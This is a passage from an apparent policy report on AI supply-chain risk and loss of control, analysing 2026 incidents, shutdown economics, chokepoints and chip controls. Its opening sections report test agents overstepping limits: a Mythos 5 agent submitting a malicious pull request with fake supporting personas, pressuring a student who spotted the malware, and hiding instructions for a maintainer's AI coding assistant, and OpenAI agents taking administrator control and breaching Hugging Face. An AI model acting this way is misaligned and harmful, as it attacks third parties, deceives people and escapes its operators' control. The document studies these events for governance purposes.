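The third disclosure came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

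In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a small open-source project called myNetwork. It submitted a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainer has to approve, and created fake people to support it. According to SC Media (2026), the agent had mistaken the project for a route into its target. The agent also hid instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant in a message to another of his projects.

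A student in Texas, Sinan Can Demir, recognised the malware and warned the maintainer. The agent's accounts argued with him until he began to doubt his own judgement. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malware. The maintainer rejected the change. On 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began, AISI's security team separately noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within about an hour.

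### How each case spread and how serious it was

| Case | How it spread | What stopped or limited it | Loss of control over an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy and LiteLLM, March | Cascade from the scanner to the package, then a common cause among users | A crash exposed it, and PyPI quarantined it | None shown |
| Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, May and June | Self-spreading compromise | Companies replaced credentials, and GitHub disabled repositories | None shown |
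| LiteLLM, October | Common cause | The company withdrew the release | None shown |
| Microsoft agent-framework, November | Common cause | Security companies found it, and PyPI quarantined it | None shown |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Methods spread between agents, with a cascade into Hugging Face | Hugging Face removed them, and OpenAI shut them down | Deviation |
| Mythos 5 package, found in July | Common cause across 15 systems, then a cascade into one company | PyPI removed the package | Deviation |
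| AISI pull request, July | Attempted cascade | A student and the maintainer caught it, and AISI ended the runs | Deviation |

"Deviation" is the mildest degree that Stix and colleagues define. Nobody has published a damage estimate near their $1.4 billion threshold for any of these cases. The OpenAI case comes closest to the next degree, because containing it required rebuilding a cluster and a long investigation. All three agent cases plausibly count as loss of control under the EU Code, since the testers could not reliably direct their models. Anthropic's case is the most debatable, because the model was doing its assigned task with false information about where it was. None of the three meets the Safety Report's definition, because the operators could stop the agents once the operators intervened.

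### Early loss of control, or badly contained tests?

OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot" for loss of control. AISI writes that it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. On this reading, the damage was small because the agents were seeking exam answers, and agents with the same abilities and a more harmful objective would have done much more damage. The supply chain extended the agents' reach in all three cases, through a shared package server, a public registry and an open-source project.

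Others see an ordinary security failure. McKerchar (2026), writing for the security company Sophos, calls the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that familiar security practices still decide the outcome. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Before AISI published, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Some evidence also suggests that the test conditions mattered a great deal. In its own test, designed after the event, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

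The second reading fits Anthropic's package best. The model had wrong information, the connection was open, and a correct description of the test might have prevented the attack. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because those agents got out through previously unknown flaws. AISI's case is in between, because some runs had a faulty prompt that made the exercise look impossible without going out of bounds, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

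The explanation that a test was misconfigured also offers limited comfort to a company that deploys agents. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, compares the case with the Morris worm, which began as an experiment but got loose on the early internet in 1988, beyond its author's control. The insurer's agent also works in a misconfigured environment, with old passwords in forgotten files and more access than it needs.

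The OpenAI case is the strongest evidence so far for premise 3. Its agents gained administrator rights over part of the infrastructure they ran on, which can be enough to interfere with logs and shutdown commands. However, OpenAI does not report that the agents resisted shutdown, and the shutdown worked.

Hugging Face wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours. The commercial models failed together as a fallback because their providers had similar rules. Premise 4 would require them to share a flaw with the attacker, and they did not.

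Whether people contained these incidents "within days" depends on whether one counts from discovery or from the first action. AISI took about an hour from discovery and up to three days from the first action. OpenAI stopped its tests on the day of the July alert, but by then agents had been on the internet for 11 days, and the first note on the package server was more than two months old. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the signals that the company missed. One team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June another alert led staff to an ExploitGym run using the package server in the same way. The employees on call could have ended the run but advised that this wasn't necessary.

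## When dependence makes shutdown too costly

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had a working off-switch but did not use it because they saw no need. Operators who do see a need might still leave a system running because too much depends on it. This is a second, passive route to loss of control.

Suppose the insurer's agent has maintained the claims software for five years, and the programmers who used to do that work have left. Staff then discover that the agent has been logging in to a partner bank with a password nobody gave it. They can cut off its access in a minute, but the claims software needs repairs every few days, and nobody at the company knows how to make them.

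A company that cannot operate without an AI agent may never send the shutdown command, even though the command works. This differs from a technical failure, in which staff send the command and the agent keeps running. It also differs from ordinary vendor lock-in, which only means that changing supplier is expensive. A locked-in company can still stop using the product tomorrow if its own staff can do the work. A company that can switch between three vendors' agents in an afternoon may still be unable to operate without any of them.

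A simple inequality shows what the decision turns on. An operator who weighs only money will stop a system when

pL > s + dT

where p is the chance that the system does serious damage if it keeps running, L is the size of that damage, s is the one-off cost of switching to something else, d is the daily cost of doing without the system, and T is the number of days until a replacement works.

Suppose the insurer estimates a 5% chance that the agent will cause $500 million in damage, an expected loss of $25 million. Switching costs $1 million, and each day without the agent costs $2 million. With a tested fallback that takes over in a day, stopping costs $3 million, so the insurer stops the agent. If it needs 60 days to find and adapt a replacement, stopping costs $121 million, so it keeps the agent running. The decision also depends on who would bear the damage. If nine-tenths of it would fall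 on the partner bank, the insurer's own expected loss is only $2.5 million, and it has no financial reason to stop the agent even with the fallback.

### Would dependence really go that far?

Dependence on AI systems will commonly prevent people from shutting them down only if that dependence grows, substitutes become scarcer, and the harm from a shutdown exceeds the risk people see in keeping the systems running.

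Stix and colleagues argue that economic and strategic incentives will push AI systems into more critical work with broader permissions, until society reaches what they call a state of vulnerability. In that state, AI systems would have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause loss of control as soon as something went wrong, even an ordinary malfunction. One objection is that heavy use isn't the same as dependence. An office can use a chatbot all day and lose only an hour's work when it goes down.

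The claim about substitutes is more convincing for people than for AI models. Staff who no longer do a job lose practice or leave, and a company can't replace their knowledge in a week. For models, the claim looks wrong at first, since several companies now sell capable ones and compete for each other's customers.

As for the last condition, perceived risk can jump after an accident, and authorities then accept very large costs. Aviation regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and the United States kept it grounded for 20 months. But airlines had other aircraft to fly, and regulators acted only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

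### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of AI risks to whole societies, looks beyond the usual case of a single misaligned system and describes a scenario in which dependence goes much further. Companies buy AI tools to assist managers, and the tools turn out to do most of a manager's job. Companies that automate more of their work become faster and cheaper, so their competitors have to automate too or go out of business. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing then trade more and more with each other, until as a group they no longer need anything from other companies. Critch and Russell call this group a production web. People benefit at first because goods are cheap. Later the web's activity becomes harmful, but so gradually that nobody organises against it until the change is irreversible.

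The companies in the web depend on one another in a large supply-chain cycle. If a government shut down the automated freight company, the factories that rely on it would also stop, and then so would the power company that needs parts from those factories. Even though every off-switch worked, each shutdown would therefore cost far more than that one company was worth.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to governments and culture. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond when people want something stopped. But pensioners supply little labour and still have plenty of political influence, so voting and property rights must give people some influence independently of their labour. Neither work measures how close any real economy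 is to such a state. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their scale because it was too uncertain.

### Claude Fable 5, switched off in an evening

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of the model behind Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

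*Grounded*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that by 9:59pm software that called Fable 5 got an error message pointing to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An Indian software executive quoted in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* said the shutdown took less than ninety minutes. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access returned the next day.

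The roughly 18-day suspension seems to have done customers little harm. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* and Forrester's *Total Recall* both attribute this to the model being only three days old, so few companies had built anything important on it. The case shows that a government can have a leading model switched off worldwide within hours, but it barely tests how dependence on a model would affect a shutdown.

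The government also didn't have to pay for the interruption, which makes such an order easier to give. Anthropic complied, but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". This argument about the disruption a recall would cause will carry more weight when those people have relied on a model for years.

Some evidence also suggested that other models could substitute for Fable 5. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tried, including models from OpenAI and Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. But Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 wasn't special, and this was one fairly easy task.

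### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The US defence department had used Claude for much longer, so its attempt to stop is a better test. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* traces the dispute to talks over a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the department insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

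Hegseth told contractors to cut ties with Anthropic immediately but gave his own department six months. The department had to remove Claude from systems including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), the department's chief information officer could also grant exemptions for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists". Under that rule, the department could have kept Claude longest where it depended on it most.

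One of those places was probably Maven, a Palantir platform that analyses intelligence and supports weapons targeting. According to a source cited in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of the software. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the move as nearly complete.

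Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, quotes Palantir's technology chief as saying in October that the Pentagon had already made the switch, with no operational impact. Palantir has an interest in saying so, and the cost of the rebuilding isn't public. If he is right, a very large organisation removed a deeply embedded model within seven and a half months, which counts against the strong form of the dependence argument.

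The timetable is less reassuring, because the department spent months running a model that its own leadership called a national security risk. If Claude had been working against its operators, it would have had those months to do damage. But officials may never have believed Claude was dangerous. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

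The courts have split over the designation, which the government made under two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026).

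A real worry about control underlies the legal argument. The department feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Almost any customer of an outside model depends on its developer in the same way.

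### A cloud outage

An outage shows how disruptive it is to lose a service, but not whether anyone would choose to shut it down. On 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and thousands of other services for about 15 hours. Amazon says two automated processes interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a database that many AWS services use. Engineers restored the address by hand in under three hours, but the services that relied on the database took most of the day to recover.

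CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. Even the higher figure is less than half of the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues use, though insurance covers only part of the damage. Most customers without a backup system elsewhere could only wait, because moving to another cloud takes far longer than 15 hours.

Afterwards, Amazon switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix it. Amazon could presumably manage without it because its engineers still had another way to do the job.

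### Companies that did stop

AI developers also stopped some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training, and Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests. OpenAI lost time against its rivals through these decisions, so commercial pressure doesn't always keep a developer from stopping. But customers weren't yet using the shelved model, and a model is much easier to stop before anyone depends on it.

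Many customers already use more than one supplier. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites a survey by the investment firm a16z in which 81% of enterprises used three or more families of models. This is encouraging, but a company might use one family for code, another for images and a third for customer service. It can't rely on any of them as a fallback until it has tested that family on the work another one does.

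### Keeping shutdown affordable

Most of the practical advice amounts to making T small before anyone needs to stop. Forrester recommends listing every workflow whose code names one specific model, because each will break when that model disappears. Gartner suggests ranking the affected processes by how critical, autonomous and reversible they are and how much they depend on the model. The insurer's claims agent would probably rank near the top.

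A portable interface is a layer of software between a product and its models that lets the company redirect requests to another provider. Forrester warns that switching still takes engineering work. The layer can also become a component that all its users share, as LiteLLM was when attackers compromised it.

The insurer could test its fallback by giving a second agent a tenth of the repairs every week and switching the first one off for a full day each quarter. Even if the drill went badly, the company would have measured T instead of relying on a hopeful estimate.

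Withdrawing an agent in stages lowers the risk while keeping some of the benefit. The insurer could first remove the agent's permission to deploy code, then its access to live records, and let it keep reading bug reports while people take over the rest. This approach suits problems that develop slowly. An agent that is hiding its actions might use the remaining stages to do more damage, so the insurer also needs a plan for shutting it down all at once.

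Stix and colleagues call for emergency response plans that are wide-reaching and easy to enact. A company's plan would have to name someone who can order a shutdown at night without asking the manager whose budget would cover the cost. It should also cover work that no other model can do well enough. Gartner expects some of that work to go back to people, but this requires the company to still employ people who know how to do it. Keeping them costs money every year, so a competitor that lets them go will have lower costs, which is the same pressure that drives the production web.

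### A fallback from the same supplier

In June, Anthropic's error message sent Fable 5's customers to another Anthropic model. Fable 5 also passes requests that its safety filter blocks to Opus 4.8. Gartner advised customers not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback and to choose one for each task according to its risk. Whether a fallback works depends on what has gone wrong:

| Fallback | One model suspended | All of a maker's products banned | Cloud region down |
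|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same maker | Works | Fails | Fails if it runs in that region |
| Same model through another cloud company | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Another maker's model in the same cloud region | Works | Works | Fails |
| Staff with a manual procedure | Works, slowly | Works, slowly | Works if their tools run elsewhere |

Opus 4.8 was available in June only because the order covered two models. It would have been useless to the Pentagon, which was removing all Anthropic products. Premise 4 of the central argument can therefore be true if both the first model and the fallback depend on the same company, even when the fallback has none of the first model's faults.

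Choosing a fallback also involves a tradeoff between ease of adoption and independence. An older model from the same maker takes the least work to adopt, which makes it easier to stop the agent. But that model may have the same fault as the agent it replaces, and even another maker's model isn't fully independent.

The insurer may need two fallbacks. If a government or supplier cuts off access to the model, a similar model would be enough. If staff no longer trust the model, they need something cruder, such as a few people using a fixed program to handle only urgent claims.

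## What makes a point in the chain worth governing

The insurer can arrange a fallback for its own agent, but it can't check every dataset and package its vendor relies on. A government or a large supplier could protect thousands of companies at once by acting at one point upstream. The number of suppliers at a point is only one factor in choosing where to act.

### One place to govern, one place to fail

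A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever governs them can affect everyone downstream. This makes it a convenient place to enforce a rule, but its failure or capture can also harm every customer downstream. A chokepoint fails when it stops working or passes on a fault. Someone captures it by gaining the power to use it for their own ends, whether by breaking in, bribing an employee or owning the company.

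A government order like the one that suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 would be a very efficient way to contain a dangerous model. But a suspension by an intruder with the right credentials, or by an official acting on a mistake, could cut off customers who depend on the model for something vital.

Regulators may be tempted to protect a small group of suppliers because five are easier to inspect than five hundred. But when companies share a supplier, they can all fail together. As in the ten-services example, the chance of that is at least the chance that the shared cause occurs. If a government required every company to download models from one approved host, inspection would be easier, but an attacker who compromised that host could reach all of those companies.

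The industry has few natural barriers that would contain such a failure. Cen and colleagues grouped organisations that shared many neighbours on their map into clusters, yet 55.4% of the links ran between clusters. They conclude that the network is sensitive to the failure of the few companies that connect the clusters. This evidence is only suggestive, because the links include investments and partnerships, and an investment doesn't pass a poisoned dataset from one company to another.

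### Four criteria for governing compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power, or compute, is easier to govern than the other things that go into an AI system. They rate each on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it asks | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Can outsiders find it? | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludability | Can its holder keep others from using it? | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
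| Quantifiability | Can outsiders measure how much there is? | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Supplier concentration | Do a few suppliers control it? | High | Low | Medium | High |

Compute is a good point to govern mainly because it is physical. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, which is hard to hide. Two users can't use the same capacity at the same time, and whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed. By contrast, anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

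The researchers acknowledge that they looked only at deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of compute, and that this biases the comparison toward their conclusion. They also note that satellite images can reveal a data centre but not which models it runs, and that developers might one day spread training across many smaller sites.

The ratings date from February 2024, and later events have changed some of them. Large training sites have become easier to find. According to a record in Cen and colleagues' dataset, xAI's Colossus was running on 100,000 H100s by December 2024. At the same power per chip, it would draw about 128 megawatts.

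Compute's high rating for excludability needs a qualification, because cutting off a paying customer is much easier than removing software that has already created its own accounts. Sastry and colleagues wrote that operators could easily expel hackers once they had detected them. But after OpenAI's own agents gained administrator control of a research cluster in July 2026, staff found a version of the model still running ten days after the alert.

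For trained models, excludability depends on who has the weights. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because its customers never had the weights, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. Hosted models should therefore be rated high on excludability and open-weight models low. The high rating for concentration also looks out of date, at least for models below the very best. The Pentagon was testing replacements for Claude from three other companies within four months of deciding to remove it.

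Some data has become easier to withhold. Reddit indicated in 2025 that any commercial use of its data would need a licence, and Cen and colleagues cite an estimate of around $70 million for its agreement with OpenAI. But people can still plant text on the many sites that remain open to crawlers. The ratings for algorithms are the least out of date, since published methods are as easy to copy as before.

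### Three more tests for loss of control

The four criteria help a government judge whether it could control something, but not whether doing so would keep AI systems under human control. ASML's lithography machines do very well on all four. The old file containing the partner bank's password does badly on all four, because nobody remembers it, anyone who finds it can copy it, counting it is pointless, and every company has its own files. Yet the insurer's agent used that password to get into the bank.

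A point in the chain lies on a path to loss of control if a fault or an attacker there could disable part of the control loop, such as the operators' logs or their stop command. A point is also worth governing if someone there could restore control when the deployer can't. For example, a cloud company can cut off an agent that ignores the insurer that deployed it.

Regulators also need to know whether they can reverse an action, because they will sometimes be wrong and can act sooner when a mistake is easy to undo. General access to Fable 5 returned the day after the government lifted its order. By contrast, a developer that leaves out a good dataset because of a false alarm may have to train the model again. Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, but a developer that withholds them can still release them later, which is a reason to wait when the risk is unclear. However, waiting also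 delays access for defenders, who use open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did when it analysed the July break-in.

An action must also take effect before the harm is out of reach. The delay has three parts:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the action to work

OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for 11 days when an alert led staff to stop them. Almost all the delay came before anyone gave the order, so a faster off-switch would have helped less than acting on the earlier warnings. Stopping chip deliveries has the opposite problem, because a government could give the order tomorrow, but it might take years to affect an agent that is already running.

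Timing also determines which remedies are left. In their stakeholder analysis, Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm: prevention reduces it before it occurs, recourse halts it, repair corrects it, and reparation compensates the victims. Compensation might be enough for a wrongly rejected job applicant, but it can't restore control of a system that nobody can reach. Governing against the worst cases therefore has to rely on prevention and recourse.

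A point can pass all seven tests and still be hard to govern because the tools don't exist. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists unsolved problems that include verifying what a chip is computing, verifying which data trained a model, and mapping the supply chain.

### What the 2026 map measures

Cen and colleagues' map of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links is an attempt at such mapping. To measure concentration, they used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists normally apply to market shares. If n companies have shares s₁ to sₙ, the index is

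H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 when one company has the whole market and 1/n when n companies have equal shares. Four suppliers with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give an H of 0.30. Dividing 1 by 0.30 gives 3.3, so this market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal suppliers.

The researchers calculated the index for established ties between companies in different parts of the map. The last column gives the number of companies divided by 1/H, which shows how far each part is from equality.

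| Part of the map | Companies | H | Equivalent number of equal companies (1/H) | Companies per equal company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18.4 | 40 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 27.6 | 44 |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38.2 | 15 |

Compute is the most concentrated by the index. But the researchers advise comparing 1/H with the number of companies, and by that measure models are slightly more uneven than compute. Data is the least concentrated by both measures.

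A company's share in these figures is its part of the publicly reported ties, not its market share. The researchers count the same type of tie between the same two companies once for each month in which documents report it. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months of the data. A contract that two companies announce once and then use for years without further publicity may count only once.

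A low concentration index on this map doesn't prove that customers have alternatives. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%. That share alone would contribute more than 0.8 to an index based on sales of those chips, at least 15 times the map's figure for compute and hardware. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the map's compute and hardware category covers much more than GPUs.

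The search also started from 36 model developers. Cen and colleagues note that 1/H for models is below 36 and take this as a sign of concentration and good coverage. It is weak evidence for either, because starting the search from those 36 companies made them prominent.

They also report that concentration has risen since 2022. The top tenth's share of ties rose, but so did 1/H, the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same H. The most likely explanation is that the leading companies added ties faster than the many small newcomers did, not that fewer companies now matter.

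The researchers ranked organisations from upstream to downstream using SpringRank, a score that works even when a network contains cycles. In a simple chain, it gives the order of the links. TSMC was furthest upstream at 1.60, and the United States, as a buyer, was lowest at −0.79. ASML supplies TSMC and so belongs above it, but it isn't among the six highest. The ranking included only organisations with at least 50 ties, and a search built around model developers would find few of ASML's sales.

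Which organisation to govern also depends on whether a regulator prioritises position in the chain or number of connections. In the compute part of the map, Nvidia has ties to 165 organisations outside its own cluster, while TSMC has only 27. A regulator would start with TSMC to find the origin of chips, but with Nvidia to reach many buyers directly.

### How far an upstream rule reaches

A rule on an upstream company helps only if its effect survives the steps below. Hopkins and colleagues studied this with fairness rules. Suppose the developer of a base model trains it so that one attribute of the input, such as a job applicant's sex, barely affects the output. A customer then fine-tunes the model with a different fairness aim. Let ε_p be how strongly the attribute affects the base model's output, and ε_v how strongly it affects the fine-tuned model's. Let η_v be how far the customer falls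 short of its own aim, and ‖r‖ the size of the weights it learns during fine-tuning. Their theorem gives

(ε_v / ε_p) C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v C₆

where C₅ and C₆ depend on the models and the types of rule. The customer can undo the developer's work by letting ε_v grow. But this raises the lower limit on ‖r‖, and if ‖r‖ has to grow far enough, so does η_v, which takes the customer further from its own aim. An upstream rule therefore can't guarantee a result downstream, though it can make some results more costly.

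The researchers then trained more than 10,000 image models to distinguish land birds from water birds, regardless of whether the background showed land or water. The more strictly they enforced fairness in the base model, the more accuracy the fine-tuned models lost for the same level of fairness. The fairness rule in the base model affected this trade-off more than the customer's choice of rule.

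These were small image classifiers, and fine-tuning changed only their final layer. A vendor that adjusts more of a language model probably has more freedom to undo the developer's work. Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code suggests the vendor may even do so by accident. The bird experiment also doesn't establish whether fine-tuning would affect a model's tendency to obey a stop command in the same way it affects fairness.

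Rules that require companies to explain their systems can also weaken along the chain. In a chain of d organisations, let E_d be the expected squared error in the explanation from the one furthest upstream, and E₁ the error in the explanation that the last one gives. Hopkins and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions,

E₁ ≤ C₃^(d−1) E_d + C₄(1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2))

where C₃ and C₄ are constants. If C₃ is 2 and the chain has five organisations, the original error can grow up to 16 times, before counting the errors that companies add along the way. This is a worst case, and the original error shrinks if C₃ is below 1. But a law that makes only the insurer explain its agent's decisions may produce poor explanations unless the companies upstream supply very accurate ones. In simulations, people who followed an explanation passed along the chain had to change more about themselves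 to reverse a decision than people with a direct explanation did.

Denying access to a chip or model is more dependable than trying to shape how a model behaves, because customers may be able to undo the shaping by fine-tuning. A customer whose chips never arrive, or whose hosted model is switched off by its developer, can only look for another supplier, and a concentrated market has few. Concentration is therefore more useful to a regulator that wants to deny access than to one that wants to change a model's behavior.

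### Six points compared

The ratings below are rough judgements. Those for the first four criteria are based on Sastry and colleagues' ratings, adjusted for later events and because several of these points are organisations, not inputs. Those for the other three criteria are based on experiments, such as the data-poisoning studies, and on the incidents of 2026.

| Point | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated | On a path to loss of control | Reversible | In time |
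|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | High | High | High | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Cloud | High | High | High | Medium | High | High | High |
| Data suppliers | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Base-model developers | Medium | High if hosted, low if open-weight | Low | Medium | High | High if hosted, low if open-weight | High if hosted, low if open-weight |
| Model and package hosts | High | Medium | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
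| Deployers | Low | Low | Low | Low | High | High | High |

The supply chain tends to be most concentrated far from the point where people usually lose or keep control of an AI system. Chipmaking is concentrated because the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Control over a deployed agent depends on who holds its passwords, reads its logs and can send the stop command, and those people work at thousands of separate companies.

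Fabrication still matters, because chips limit who can build the next generation of models. Governing it could keep a dangerous system from being built or give people more time to prepare for one. But a government that relied on this would have to recognize the danger long in advance.

Governing deployers alone would also leave large gaps. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips, so regulators can't expect to find every copy, especially a stolen one. They also argue that a model could do serious harm inside the company that built it. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument, since OpenAI was still testing the agents and a rule that covered only released products would not have applied to them. Hopkins and colleagues note, however, that large customers can influence model and infrastructure providers, so a deployer such as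 a big insurer could insist on better logs, while a small one would have to take what the vendor offers.

Cloud companies have the best ratings overall. They can stop an agent within minutes and restart it if the alarm was false. Their main weakness is knowing when to act, because they can measure how much computing a customer uses without knowing what it is for. Looking more closely would intrude on every customer's privacy. Also, if an agent copied itself to a few dozen chips elsewhere, the cloud company that first hosted it could not stop the copy.

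A regulator that relied on the map's upstream ranking would probably overlook model hosts. Hugging Face has 140 supply ties on the map, less than half of OpenAI's 311, but it reaches 942 organisations within two steps, compared with OpenAI's 852. Yet when the researchers limited the ranking to models, Hugging Face was among the most downstream organisations, probably because so many developers supply models to it. Package registries can have similar reach. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package for everyone at once, although 15 systems had already run it.

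Data is the least concentrated part of the supply chain, but poisoned text can plant a command in an agent. A strict rule for data suppliers such as Scale AI would not cover people who comment on web pages. It is therefore most practical to govern most training data through the model developer, which decides what goes into a training run and can remove a bad source before the run begins.

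## Controls on chips and data centres

The best time to stop a dangerous AI model is before anyone trains it, because afterwards people can copy the weights to machines that no government can find. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, which are physical goods from a few suppliers, so a government can withhold them more easily than data or algorithms. Sastry and colleagues expect controls on computing power to help governments see who is building large models, influence who gets the chips, and punish those who break the rules.

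Some of the measures below keep developers from building a dangerous model, and others help people stop one that is already running. The first kind comes too late for the insurer's agent, because its model already exists.

### Export controls

Companies need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship advanced AI chips or chipmaking equipment to certain countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) dates the tighter controls on China to October 2022. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari writes that BIS defines the restricted chips by their performance and that the equipment controls cover ASML's EUV machines.

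A Chinese developer that can't get enough chips has to train its next large model later or make it smaller. Chip controls therefore act very early on the path to loss of control, but only in the countries they target, and they don't affect existing models.

The controls were in force in December 2026, though their strictness has varied. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Trump administration allowed case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and that Nvidia has since stopped selling it there. In early December, congressional leaders cleared three stricter bills, none of them yet law, for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The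 Match Act would direct US officials to negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools and then apply American controls abroad. ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China.

### Location checks

The third bill, the Chip Security Act, is meant to reveal whether exported chips have moved. One way to check is to send a chip a question and time its answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server that asked can't exceed

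d ≤ ct / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the answer arrives. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away, so it can't be in Shanghai. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays. The chip must also sign its answer with a key that nobody can copy, or another computer in Singapore could answer for it.

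Location checks help enforce export controls by making smuggling harder. They might also help investigators find a cluster that is running a stolen model, but they don't reveal what a chip is computing.

The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law passes to require a tracking mechanism. Options include timed signals and "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who has no legal background, sensibly objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

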